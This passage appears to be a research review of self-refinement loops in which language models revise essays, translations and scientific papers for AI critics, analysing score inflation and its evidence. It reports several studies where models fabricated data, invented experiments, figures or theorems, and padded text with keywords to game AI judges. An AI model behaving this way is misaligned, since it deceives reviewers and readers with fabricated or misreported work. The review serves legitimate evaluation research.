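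The second pair of figures makes the models look better than they are, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for marking. In a more informative test, Gemini saw the whole checklist but had to work out for itself which items it had missed. It reached 75.8%, so it could evidently fix many of its answers but had not known what a good answer required. Models could also stop revising when they considered an answer finished, and most did so around the third or fourth turn, even though no model passed more than 31.3% of the problems. Lee and colleagues did not ask the models to score themselves, but stopping early on a failed answer is an error of judgement similar to scoring it too highly.

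The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that by 2026 research had largely moved toward loops that check revisions against something outside the model. Its main lesson is that the quality of the feedback limits how well a refinement loop can work.

### Have newer models outgrown the problem?

The best evidence that self-refinement can produce real gains comes from literary translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated translations by four models, including GPT-5.2, in seven language pairs. Simply asking a model to improve its translation raised the overall quality score for all four models, by 4.4 to 12.2 points out of 100. This contradicts the flat human scores in the Yoruba test. The languages may explain the difference, since a model can usually understand English or Japanese, but if it misreads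 a Yoruba sentence, it cannot fix the translation by rereading.

Most of the improvement was in style, terminology and fluency. For GPT-5.2, style and terminology together rose by 6.5 points, while accuracy fell by 1.2. Accuracy also fell for two of the other three models. Human judges who compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions side by side rated accuracy more favorably, preferring the revision in 76% of the cases where they had a preference. They preferred it in 37 of 40 such cases in Spanish, but only 14 of 27 in German.

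When Tan and colleagues had each model list the errors in a translation before revising it, the overall gain was smaller than with the plain request for all four models. For DeepSeek-V3, the gain was 1.7 points instead of 7.8. DeepSeek-V3 was also no more likely to change words it had translated with low confidence than other words. It seems to have rewritten the whole text toward its preferred style instead of finding and fixing mistakes.

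*MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, offers weaker evidence of improvement. Its critic's scores rose to a perfect 10 for clarity and layout within four rounds. The paper notes that a critic might score later versions higher because it expects them to be better. To test this, a model compared versions without knowing which came first, and it consistently preferred the later ones. Expectation therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two AI judges could also agree because they share the same preferences.

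*Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared revision with and without feedback from an AI judge. A model working with little reasoning drafted patents for nine inventions, and the judge scored them. After four rounds of revision with the judge's feedback, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. Generic revision without feedback raised it to 6.33, about 70% of the gain achieved with feedback. The remaining 0.38 points could come from better drafting or a closer fit to that judge, and the paper warns against treating gains in judge scores as equal gains in professional quality.

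Other recent papers found that self-evaluation got worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated self-improvement steadily widened the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser revised the instructions for another model. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. This raised the score but added no content.

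Training can also inflate a model's self-evaluation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model trained on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. A Qwen model also judged the answers in two of those three runs and approved many more of the wrong ones after training, so a critic from another model family would not have been a reliable defence.

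*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the main test on current models. Seven models each wrote data science projects, with code and a short paper, and revised them twice. Every model also graded its own and the others' projects against a 26-item rubric, using the code and a record of whether it ran. The table compares each model's grades for its own final projects with the average grade from the other six.

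| Model | Average grade from the other six (%) | Own grade minus that average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36 | +4 |

The models that produced the strongest projects graded their own work below the average grade from the other six models, while two of the weaker models graded theirs far above it. GLM-5.3 Flash was an exception, with the worst projects and almost no inflation. These gaps don't measure self-preference alone, because they also reflect how strictly each model grades everyone. Opus 5.5, for example, is a harsh grader generally but could still be easier on itself than on others. The six-model average is also not equivalent to a human grade. On a separate set of student projects, all seven models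 gave lower marks than human teaching assistants, by 6 to 48 points on average.

These figures measure inflation only at the end of the process, but Alexander also reports grades for Haiku 4.5's first submissions. Haiku gave them 54% on average and the other models gave them 4%, a gap of 50 points. By the last version, Haiku's average had risen to about 82% and the other models' to 45%, so inflation had shrunk to about 37 points. However, most of these projects had a different model as critic during revision, and the critic saw only the current submission. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a same-model critic that keeps its history, the setup in which inflation grew in the essay study.

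The 2024 results suggest that inflation grows less in more capable models. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and in Xu and colleagues' tests the largest LLaMA2 model's bias levelled off after the fifth round while the two smaller models' bias kept growing. But GPT-4's bias grew more than GPT-3.5's in the Yoruba check, where GPT-3.5 had little room left on the scale. For current models, the evidence for a lower level of inflation is better than the evidence for slower growth. Tan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report outside scores but no self-scores, and Alexander's loop mostly pairs different models. A fair guess is that the strongest current models inflate less, but nobody has shown that their inflation stops growing when they review their own work in one long conversation.

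### From essays and translations to papers

The studies apply best to loops that only revise a manuscript. Such a loop has the same parts as the essay experiment, including a critic that judges prose and an author that can change only the prose. The division between style and accuracy probably carries over too. In *HLER*, clarity scores rose far more than novelty scores. The score for how credibly a paper identified cause and effect rose by 1.4 points, which was more than novelty but less than clarity. The critic assigned these scores itself, though, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the paper improved.

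The effect sizes do not transfer to research agents. A gain of 6 points on a scale that deducts 5 points for one major error has no equivalent on a conference's review scale, and the models that produced it are out of date. Research agents can also respond to criticism in ways that an essay writer in a closed loop cannot. GPT-4, as the essay writer, could answer a request for evidence about its life only by inventing some. In *HLER*, the critic asked for more robustness checks in 10 of 12 first reviews, and an agent with the data can run them.

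Research agents may fabricate data even when real data are available. In Alexander's experiment, 15 of Haiku 4.5's 21 first projects scored zero because they presented generated data as real. Revision with critics that could read the code and object raised the projects' score from the other models to 45%, compared with 8% when Haiku revised without feedback.

Critics with access to the code were much worse at catching a wrong conclusion than at catching made-up data. Alexander took one good project and planted faults in copies of it. When the download script made up its data, six of the seven models gave the project zero, while Haiku gave it 100%. When the headline result was wrong, the average grade fell only from 95% to 92%, and Opus 5.5 gave 82% with or without the error. The essay experiment could not have revealed this weakness, because a personal essay has no headline result.

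## Does revising a paper for an AI critic mostly change its style?

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured how much editing a manuscript, without new experiments, changes an AI critic's score. The study used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main computational-linguistics conferences. About a third had been rejected. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as both author and critic for ten rounds. In each round, the critic reviewed the current version and scored it from 1 to 5, and the author edited the paper in response.

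This design removes two likely causes of inflation in the 2024 studies. The critic saw only the latest version, so no shared conversation built up. The loop also kept every edit, so it could not select edits that scored well by chance. Any average gain must therefore come from changes to the text.

### Ten rounds of editing

Hatzel and colleagues gave the author three sets of instructions. In the "constrained" setting, it could make only cosmetic edits. The "default" setting neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. In the "adversarial" setting, its task was to get the paper accepted by any means, including fabrication.

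The author chose its edits from a list of types, such as clarification (explaining an existing point without adding information) and refactoring (moving and rewriting material without changing its meaning). The adversarial list added options such as inventing evidence and improving the numbers in the results.

As a baseline, the critic also scored the unedited papers ten more times. The table compares each paper's first and last scores. The effect size is Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

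| Setting | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Effect size | Rejected papers only | Accepted papers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (baseline) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Constrained | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Scores rose for 36% of papers (354) after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for 27% (267) without any editing. This baseline accounts for three-quarters of the increases seen with editing, leaving a difference of 87 papers.

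The edits may have helped more than 87 papers, because an edit can also keep a score from falling. With cosmetic editing, 220 scores fell, compared with 277 in the baseline. Rises outnumbered falls by 14 percentage points after editing, while falls slightly outnumbered rises in the baseline. The average gain would be about 0.07 points on the five-point scale if every change were a half-point step, or about 0.14 if every change were a full point. Cosmetic edits therefore did raise this critic's scores on average, but by much less than a reader might infer from the 36%.

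Qwen3.6-35B also scores papers inconsistently. When it scored each paper three times with the same prompt, the scores varied for 51% to 85% of papers, depending on the prompt. With a more consistent critic, fewer scores would rise in the baseline, and the same average gain would be easier to see.

### Why permission to fabricate did not help more

Almost the same share of scores rose whether the author could invent results (the adversarial setting) or only tidy sentences (the constrained setting). But more scores fell in the adversarial setting, where 28.5% dropped, about as many as with no edits.

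The adversarial author almost always chose to add descriptions of new experiments, comparisons or ablations (tests that remove one component of a method), even if nobody had run them. It seldom used the options for inventing evidence or improving the numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, which the next review would penalise, and that safety training may have kept the model from fabricating strong evidence. Both could be true, because describing an experiment with no striking result can draw new criticism and gives a critic little reason to rate the paper higher.

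Fabrication seemed to help rejected papers, with an effect size of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for accepted papers. Cosmetic editing also helped rejected papers most. Rejected papers' scores did not rise in the baseline, so these gains are not just a correction of unluckily low first scores. The rejected papers in the sample were shorter on average, which may have left more for an author to explain or fill in.

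However, the adversarial percentages fit a sample of 660 papers, not 984, so the adversarial author may have worked on a different set of papers than the other authors did. This uncertainty weakens the comparison between settings.

Hatzel and colleagues did not have humans judge the edited papers or check whether another model would also score them higher, so it is unknown how much of the gain was real. They are undecided themselves, because the most successful setting often used refactoring, which can substantially restructure a paper.

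The critic's scores also correlate weakly with human scores. Averaged over prompts, Qwen's scores correlated at 0.19 with the closest human review of each paper, compared with 0.31 between human reviewers. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced a smaller average error than any of the five models tested.

### One automatic rewrite of 60 papers

Hatzel and colleagues tested a claim from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) that authors can raise AI review scores by having a model rewrite their papers. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". They chose 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random, gave a model the source text of each with an AI review, and asked for a version that would score 10 out of 10. AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers. There were 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1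 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Baumann and colleagues do not report rescoring unedited papers as a baseline. This matters less for an average change than for a share of papers that improved, because they did not select papers for low scores, so noise should have raised about as many scores as it lowered.

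The evidence that the gain came from style is weaker. The rewrites added an average of 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. They added 34 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The net addition was about 34 words in a paper with up to nine pages of main text. Some of the hedging may have made the papers more accurate, since the model was prompted to keep claims within what the evidence supported.

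Word counts also do not show whether the model made things up. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions. But one paper had gained an ablation section with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. The prompts encouraged such additions because they instructed the model to supply any comparisons the reviewers had found missing, although it could not run experiments. The 0.45 points therefore combine the effects of style, possible gains in clarity and fabricated content.

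GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues connect with self-preference. The pattern is suggestive because GPT-5.1 started from a higher average than Claude, 7.3 against 6.1, and so had less room to rise. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so without a Claude rewriter, the experiment can't rule out that GPT reviewers respond more strongly to any rewrite.

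### From one rewrite to a loop

Each of these papers went through one rewrite and one new review, which is a single step of a self-refinement loop. In a full loop, the next review might include an objection to something the rewrite introduced, such as the theorem without a proof. The author might also run out of easy changes, or changes that suit the critic might keep adding up. The gain of 0.45 points in one step therefore can't be used to predict the gain after four or ten rounds.

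Hatzel and colleagues say they based their default setting on Baumann and colleagues' prompt but removed the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. In that setting, 31% of scores rose and 25% fell. The effect size was only 0.07, and the p-value of 0.012 was below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 but above their threshold of 0.001.

The missing instructions may explain much of the difference, if invented content produced part of the original gain. The amount of rewriting also differed. Baumann and colleagues' model rewrote the whole paper at once to answer every criticism, while the default prompt in *Review Arcade* specified one type of edit to address one weakness per round. Ten such edits could easily change less text than a full rewrite.

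The choice of model probably mattered too. GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than GPT-5.1 with every reviewer, and Qwen3.6-35B may be less effective than both. The original experiment also let reviewers score to a tenth of a point, which made small improvements easier to register.

The replication also may not have failed at all. In the appendix to *Review Arcade*, the prompt labelled "constrained" repeats much of Baumann and colleagues' wording, including the aim of getting the highest possible score. The prompt labelled "default" opens differently and asks for minor edits to "game" the review. If these labels are correct, the prompt closest to the original produced the largest effect in the study, but if they were swapped, the account in the main text stands.

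### Rewritten papers become more alike

Baumann and colleagues also measured how similar the papers became to one another. They converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content and language, and compared the embeddings in pairs. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. They warn that if AI reviewers favour one style, scientific writing will converge on it and unconventional work will suffer.

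The size and certainty of this effect are questionable. Sixty papers form 1,770 pairs, but the analysis reports 6,903, the number of pairs among 118 papers, so it is unclear which texts it compared. The significance test also appears to treat the pairs as independent, although each paper belongs to many of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

Even if the papers did become more alike, they did not necessarily become worse, since correcting grammar or giving every introduction a clear list of contributions also makes papers more alike. The finding matters for a self-refinement loop mainly because it fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference, under which inflation could grow with each revision. Testing this would require similarity and reference scores from every round, but Baumann and colleagues measured similarity after only one rewrite.

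### What AI reviewers favoured and human readers did not

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of the style that AI reviewers reward. Its simulation compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics, using predicted experimental results instead of running experiments. DeepSeek-R1 then played every role in a review process that accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

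The AI-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences and paragraphs. They used longer words and repeated fewer of them. Across the 200 papers, several of these features correlated with higher scores, but the AI-written papers also differed in content.

In a better test, a model rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40% polishing, and the papers' style moved toward that of the AI-written ones on most measures. The average for all the human-written papers was also 5.94, so the rephrased papers had started below average. If Li and colleagues chose them for their low scores, part of the rise could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be higher on a second reading. But scores rose with the amount of polishing, which regression would not explain. Other researchers reported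 in June 2026 that rephrasing abstracts can also raise AI review scores.

The reviewer's scores also varied with content. Human-written papers with more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation" in the abstract tended to score lower. An author revising for such a critic would have a reason to play down a paper's limitations, though the rewrites in Baumann and colleagues' experiment added hedging. After five revisions, 5% of the human-written papers had still not reached the threshold. Human reviewers at ICLR had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them.

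Li and colleagues then asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewer had most strongly preferred the AI-written one. Two of the 13 annotators judged each pair, without knowing which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. This is too few judgements to show that people generally preferred the human-written papers, but it does show that the annotators did not share the AI reviewer's consistent preference.

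This comparison may be biased in both directions. Li and colleagues removed figures and appendices from the human-written papers to hide who wrote them, which probably made those papers look weaker. Choosing the pairs with the largest score differences also selects for errors by the AI reviewer, so disagreement would probably be lower on a random sample. Six of the annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study.

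### What people thought of the revisions

The simulation also used the AI reviews to revise papers that had scored below 6. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 AI-written ones. Li and colleagues selected these papers for their low scores and did not rescore unedited copies, so regression to the mean must account for some of the gain.

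Regression to the mean could in principle account for the whole gain in the AI-written papers, because their revised average was still below 6.21, the original average for all AI-written papers. It cannot explain the whole gain in the human-written papers, because their revised average was above the original average for all human-written papers.

Three other models also scored the AI-written papers before and after revision. They can serve as held-out judges because the author used only DeepSeek-R1's reviews to revise the papers.

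| Judge | Original papers | Revised papers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the critic in the loop | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The other judges' gains average about 0.10 points. If we use that average as the reference score, the loop's reported gain of 0.30 splits into 0.10 points of improvement and 0.20 points of increased inflation. The inflation figure includes regression to the mean, which affects DeepSeek-R1's scores most because the selection was based on its low scores. The improvement figure may be too high, since the other models could favor the same prose style as DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough because they come from only 22 papers, but they suggest that most of the loop's gain did not carry over to other judges.

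Human readers found that the revisions had fixed some problems. Li and colleagues examined 117 criticisms that appeared in the AI review of an original paper but not in the review of its revision. Two co-authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 of the problems had improved. For the other 36, about 31%, at least one reader did not see an improvement. Some of these criticisms may have disappeared by chance, because an AI reviewer does not list the same faults every time. A second review of the original papers would have shown how often that happens.

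Li and colleagues report that 46.55% of the problems that text edits could fix had improved, based on a total of 174. Their own counts give a total of 194, which would make it 42%. Either figure modestly supports their conclusion that revision improved the papers. The co-authors who judged the changes knew which passage had been revised, and they checked only whether it addressed a particular criticism. They did not compare whole papers, so they could have missed new faults elsewhere.

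### Is clearer writing a real improvement?

One could object that none of this is gaming, because a clearer paper is a better paper. Although Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, they reply that laundering happens without human oversight, serves the AI reviewer's preferences and makes papers more alike. Those are reasons for a conference to be wary of AI scores, but they do not show that the rewritten papers were no better.

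The objection is partly right. Review guidelines usually treat clarity as one of several criteria, so a clearer paper deserves a somewhat higher overall score. But if the experiments have not changed, its soundness score should not rise unless the reviewer had misunderstood them before. *APRES* makes a similar distinction: rewriting can do little for a paper whose method performs poorly, but it may do a lot for one whose writing kept reviewers from seeing its value.

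Some evidence suggests that AI critics reward something other than readability. In Li and colleagues' polishing experiment, the papers' vocabulary became more complex as their scores rose. The papers came to resemble AI-written ones, which had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.3, compared with 11.5 for human-written papers. The formula uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. By that measure, the polished papers had become harder to read, but the formula is crude and cannot detect whether an argument is better organized.

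There is also evidence that people like some of these revisions. *APRES* collected human participants' reasons for preferring revised papers. But preferring one version does not show that every part of it is better. In a study by Tan and colleagues, translators gave refined translations higher overall scores even when the translations had become less accurate.

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compared AI scores for the initial and final versions of the same conference papers, whose human authors had revised the substance more than the framing and context. The final versions also included author names, and the effects of the names and the new content on the score offset each other. If adding names can cancel out the effect of a real revision, a small rise in score after cosmetic editing is weak evidence of improvement.

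Human readers could provide better evidence by scoring the original and edited versions separately for clarity and soundness, without knowing which is which. If the edits mainly improve clarity, both human and AI clarity scores should rise, while soundness scores should change little. If the AI critic's soundness score rises and the human one does not, the critic's soundness score probably reflects presentation as well as evidence. Readers could also answer factual questions about the method, to show whether they understood the edited version better or just liked it more.

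It would also be useful to compare revisions by the critic's own model with revisions by a professional human editor. A critic that rewards clarity should score equally clear versions about the same. If it scores its own model's version higher, familiarity is a more likely explanation than clarity.

One test that does not depend on human taste is to plant a serious mistake in a paper and have a model polish the text without correcting it. Clearer writing should make the mistake easier to find, so the critic should report it more often and the score should fall. If the score rises as much as it does for a sound paper, the critic is rewarding the polish.

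## Does revision improve papers when the agent can run experiments?

An agent that can run experiments can answer a critic's objection with new evidence instead of new wording. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on 30 ICLR submissions. The critic in the revision loop and a held-out judge both scored the revised papers higher, and Vats and colleagues concluded that the papers had really improved. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the main figures are for each paper's best revision, which overstates the gains.

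### The AppliedScientist experiment

ICLR had rejected 25 of the papers and accepted the other five as borderline cases. All had public reviews and code that could run on a single GPU. Twelve were about language processing, and the rest covered computer vision, graph learning, time series and reinforcement learning.

In each of five rounds, the author received the latest manuscript and code with a set of comments. It could search the literature, change the code, run experiments and rewrite the text, and it kept all its earlier drafts, results and feedback. The fresh-context critic read only the manuscript, searched an index of about a million papers for related work, and returned numbered weaknesses, suggestions and a score, which the author also saw. The five rounds took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

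The author also had to keep the paper's central contribution and record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would require a different contribution.

The experiment compared three sources of guidance:

- Human reviews first: the original ICLR reviews guided the first revision, and the AI critic guided the other four.
- AI reviews throughout: the AI critic guided all five revisions.
- Self-revision: the author received the same prompt every round, asking it to review its own manuscript and list improvements. The critic scored the results, but the author never saw its comments or scores.

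Vats and colleagues tried several models as the critic and found that DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed best with human ratings. They do not name the model used as the author, so it is unclear whether the author and critic shared a model. The results therefore do not show how a critic would behave if it used the same model as the author.

### The best revision and the last one

In the condition that began with human reviews, the critic's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision, a gain of 1.16 points. The average score from the held-out judge, a public AI reviewing tool called the Stanford Reviewer, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. When all the reviews came from AI, the critic's final scores were nearly the same, while self-revision produced much smaller gains.

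The loop always continued from the latest draft, so Vats and colleagues picked out the best revisions afterwards. They published the critic's score from every round for ten papers, which they describe as randomly selected. The table shows averages calculated from those scores.

| Version | Average critic score | Papers scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 | 4 of 10 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 | 4 of 10 |
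| Revision 2 | 5.1 | 4 of 10 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 | 7 of 10 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 | 7 of 10 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 | 7 of 10 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 | 10 of 10 |

These papers gained 1.3 points at the best revision but only 0.5 at the last one. With ten papers, a gain of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, although Vats and colleagues report that average scores across all 30 papers rose steadily over the rounds.

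A paper's best revision may be better than its last, but the scores vary too much for that to be the whole explanation. One paper on time series originally scored 7, and its five revisions scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Each draft built on the one before, so the paper's quality is unlikely to have fallen by three points in one round and recovered in the next. Across the ten papers, the revisions' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points around each paper's average. If all of that variation were noise, choosing the best of five revisions would add about 1.25 points even if no paper improved. Some of the variation must reflect real changes, so the effect of selection is probably smaller. Scoring each original paper five more times and reporting the highest score would have given a fair baseline.

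*Prompt-to-Paper* can turn a critic's comments into a plan for new experiments, extend its earlier code, run it and update every section of the paper, but it also uses its own score to decide whether to keep the result. It records how much each revision changed the score, which could help the author agent learn which changes the critic scores highly.

### Comparing the critic with the held-out judge

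The critic and the Stanford Reviewer use different scales. If the scales were the same, inflation would have grown by 0.51 points, from −0.13 to 0.38. The critic gives whole numbers, while the Stanford Reviewer, according to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*, rates seven aspects of a paper and combines the ratings with a linear regression fitted to the human scores of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. A regression fitted to noisy ratings produces scores closer to the average than the ratings themselves, so a given improvement in a paper may raise them less.

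The ten papers with published scores show this difference. The original papers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 for the critic and 0.62 for the Stanford Reviewer. The gains at the best revision were 1.4 of these standard deviations for the critic and 1.3 for the Stanford Reviewer. The gap between 1.16 and 0.65 is therefore weak evidence that inflation grew.

It also does not show that inflation stayed constant, because it is unclear which version the Stanford Reviewer's 6.15 refers to. If it is the version the critic scored highest, noise in the Stanford Reviewer's scores should not raise the average. If it is the version the Stanford Reviewer scored highest, selection exaggerates both gains. Two of the ten papers have a lower Stanford score at their best revision than in their original form, which fits the first reading better but could also happen under the second.

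More convincingly, Vats and colleagues report that the Stanford Reviewer's scores rose over successive revisions, a pattern that does not depend on choosing the best revision. They conclude that the gains are genuine and not the result of optimising for a single reviewer. The evidence that the gains are not specific to one reviewer is stronger than the evidence that they are genuine. Both judges are AI systems that read a manuscript and search for related papers, so they may share preferences and blind spots, as Mueller's panels of AI reviewers did.

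Neither judge checked the experiments. The critic was prompted to leave auditing the code to other reviewers, but the loop had none. No human reviewed the revised papers either. Jiang and Ng found that their tool's scores correlated with a single human reviewer's at 0.42, about the same as the 0.41 between two humans. But that test compared different conference submissions, so it doesn't show whether the tool can recognise an improvement between two versions of one paper, especially when the author has revised it to satisfy another AI critic.

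For the ten papers with published scores, the original human reviewers gave an average of 3.9, while each AI judge gave about 5.3. This suggests that both AI judges were lenient from the start, though the human reviewers used a different scale. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, note that ICLR reviewers could give only certain scores, which were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 in 2024 and 2025. One chart in *AppliedScientist* starts with the human average and then switches to the AI critic's scores, so part of the first rise comes from the change of judge.

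The comparison with self-revision relies only on scores from the critic that had guided the other two conditions, because the Stanford Reviewer did not score the self-revised papers. Papers revised to answer that critic's objections might score better with it even if they were no better overall. But the critic also gave the author information from its literature search, which could have made the papers better. Stanford Reviewer scores for the self-revised papers would help separate the two explanations.

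### Can a fresh-context critic still reward revision?

In one published example, revision improved the substance of a paper. The example also shows how a paper's history can reach a critic that has no memory. The paper is about backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the input makes a model misbehave. The trigger covers 10% of the image, which damages the output even if nobody has attacked the model. According to the AI review, the new version separated the two effects, which editing the prose could not have done. Of a 76.4% loss in image quality, 30.4 percentage points came from covering part of the image and 46.0 from the backdoor.

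The manuscript also mentioned that its earlier evaluation had been flawed. The critic listed this self-correction as a strength and called it "rare and commendable". The correction deserves some credit, but a paper that had measured the effect properly from the start would have had no mistake to report. So a fresh-context critic can reward a paper for having been revised if the manuscript describes the revision.

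### Weaknesses in execution and in the idea

Vats and colleagues divide criticisms into two kinds. Execution weaknesses include missing baselines (other methods to compare against), weak evidence, unsupported claims and unclear writing. Idea weaknesses concern the contribution's novelty or significance. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the criticisms of 500 other rejected ICLR papers and attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both.

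In the revision experiment, the agent resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85%) but only 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11%). Vats and colleagues do not say who decided whether a weakness was resolved. They discuss objections that remained in the final review, so a weakness may have counted as resolved when the critic stopped raising it. If so, some criticisms might have disappeared by chance, which is also a problem in Li and colleagues' study of revised papers.

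The counts are also inconsistent. If the agent resolved 2 of 18 idea weaknesses, 16 should remain, but Vats and colleagues found 17 in the final reviews, perhaps because the critic raised a new one. The ten papers with detailed results also account for 75 of the 150 execution weaknesses and 13 of the 18 idea weaknesses, so either those papers are unusual or the totals leave out some of the 30 papers. Still, these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 85% and 11%.

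A review-and-revise loop can readily fix a missing baseline because the criticism already describes the work needed. If the paper lacks a comparison with a particular method, the agent can find that method's code, run it on the same data and add a row to the results table. Any honest result answers the objection, even if the other method performs better. Resolving a weakness therefore makes the paper more informative but does not always strengthen its case.

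More experiments and clearer writing usually can't resolve an objection to novelty, because they don't change what other groups have already published. The author can explain a difference that the critic missed or claim less, but otherwise the paper needs a new contribution. The agent was not allowed to replace the contribution, so the low success rate is partly a result of its instructions. An agent allowed to do so might score higher, but it would no longer be revising the same paper.

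*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives examples of problems that remain after competent execution. A reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in the first drafts of five papers written by research agents, and gave all five a 5 for verifiability but only 2 or 3 for novelty. One paper tested an adjustment that had little to correct, so its finding of no effect was largely predictable. More data could make that result more precise without making the question more interesting. The agents fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11, but nobody reviewed the final versions, so it is unknown whether the changes worked.

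The surviving objections to the idea also provide a rough check on whether the critic in *AppliedScientist* became more lenient. The central contribution did not change, and the critic mostly kept its objections to novelty, which it might have dropped if it had become more lenient about everything. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 objections that cited specific earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the criticism. In two cases, though, the cited work was an earlier version of the same paper, which is a poor reason to call a submission unoriginal. The surviving objections are also only a partial check on leniency, because a critic can repeat an objection while giving it less weight in the score.

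### Systems that limit what may change

*APRES* revises only presentation and blocks edits to results tables. Its critic uses a rubric, created by another search process, that is meant to predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first year. Its author agent proposes small search-and-replace edits for up to 120 iterations.

With OpenAI's o3, borderline papers gained 3.33 points on the rubric and clearly rejected papers gained 2.98. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were 2.86 and 3.34. Averaged across the two models, the two groups gained almost the same amount. The borderline papers reached higher final scores, but they also started higher. *APRES* concludes from the higher final scores that its revisions are better at fixing presentation than deep scientific flaws. The rejected papers may have gained as much because they had more bad writing to fix. Kargaran and colleagues found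 that reviewers of low-rated papers tended to criticise the writing as well as the experiments and methods. Another possible explanation is that the rubric rewards better presentation even when the science is weak.

*APRES* includes a blind comparison by people, which *AppliedScientist* lacks. Three readers with machine-learning experience compared the original and revised versions of each of 364 papers, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%). About 74% of the individual votes went to the revisions. This is good evidence that readers preferred the edited papers, but they did not check whether the text still described the experiments correctly. *APRES* acknowledges that the author could have introduced subtle errors despite its instructions.

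*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures signs of disconnected reasoning in AI-generated papers, such as repeated passages and tables that no other section mentions. Its system shows the author where these problems occur. A second model then checks each changed paragraph against the original manuscript, experiment outputs and code, and restores the previous wording if those sources do not support the change.

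Without the second model, the author could improve the measurements without improving the paper. In one case, it removed a repeated sentence along with four useful citations. In another, it scattered references to three sections, three tables and two figures through a conclusion. The full system added one reference, to a table that supported a claim, and explained what the table showed.

Removing the second model from the system brought the measurements closer to those of human papers, to a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the full system. But the revisions then failed checks meant to protect the paper's content in 23% of rounds, compared with none for the full system. An evaluator looking only at the measurements would have chosen the version that failed the content checks more often. Oh and colleagues did not have people judge whether the full system's papers were better, and the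 system's checks cannot make an uninteresting experiment worthwhile.

### How does this compare with human revision?

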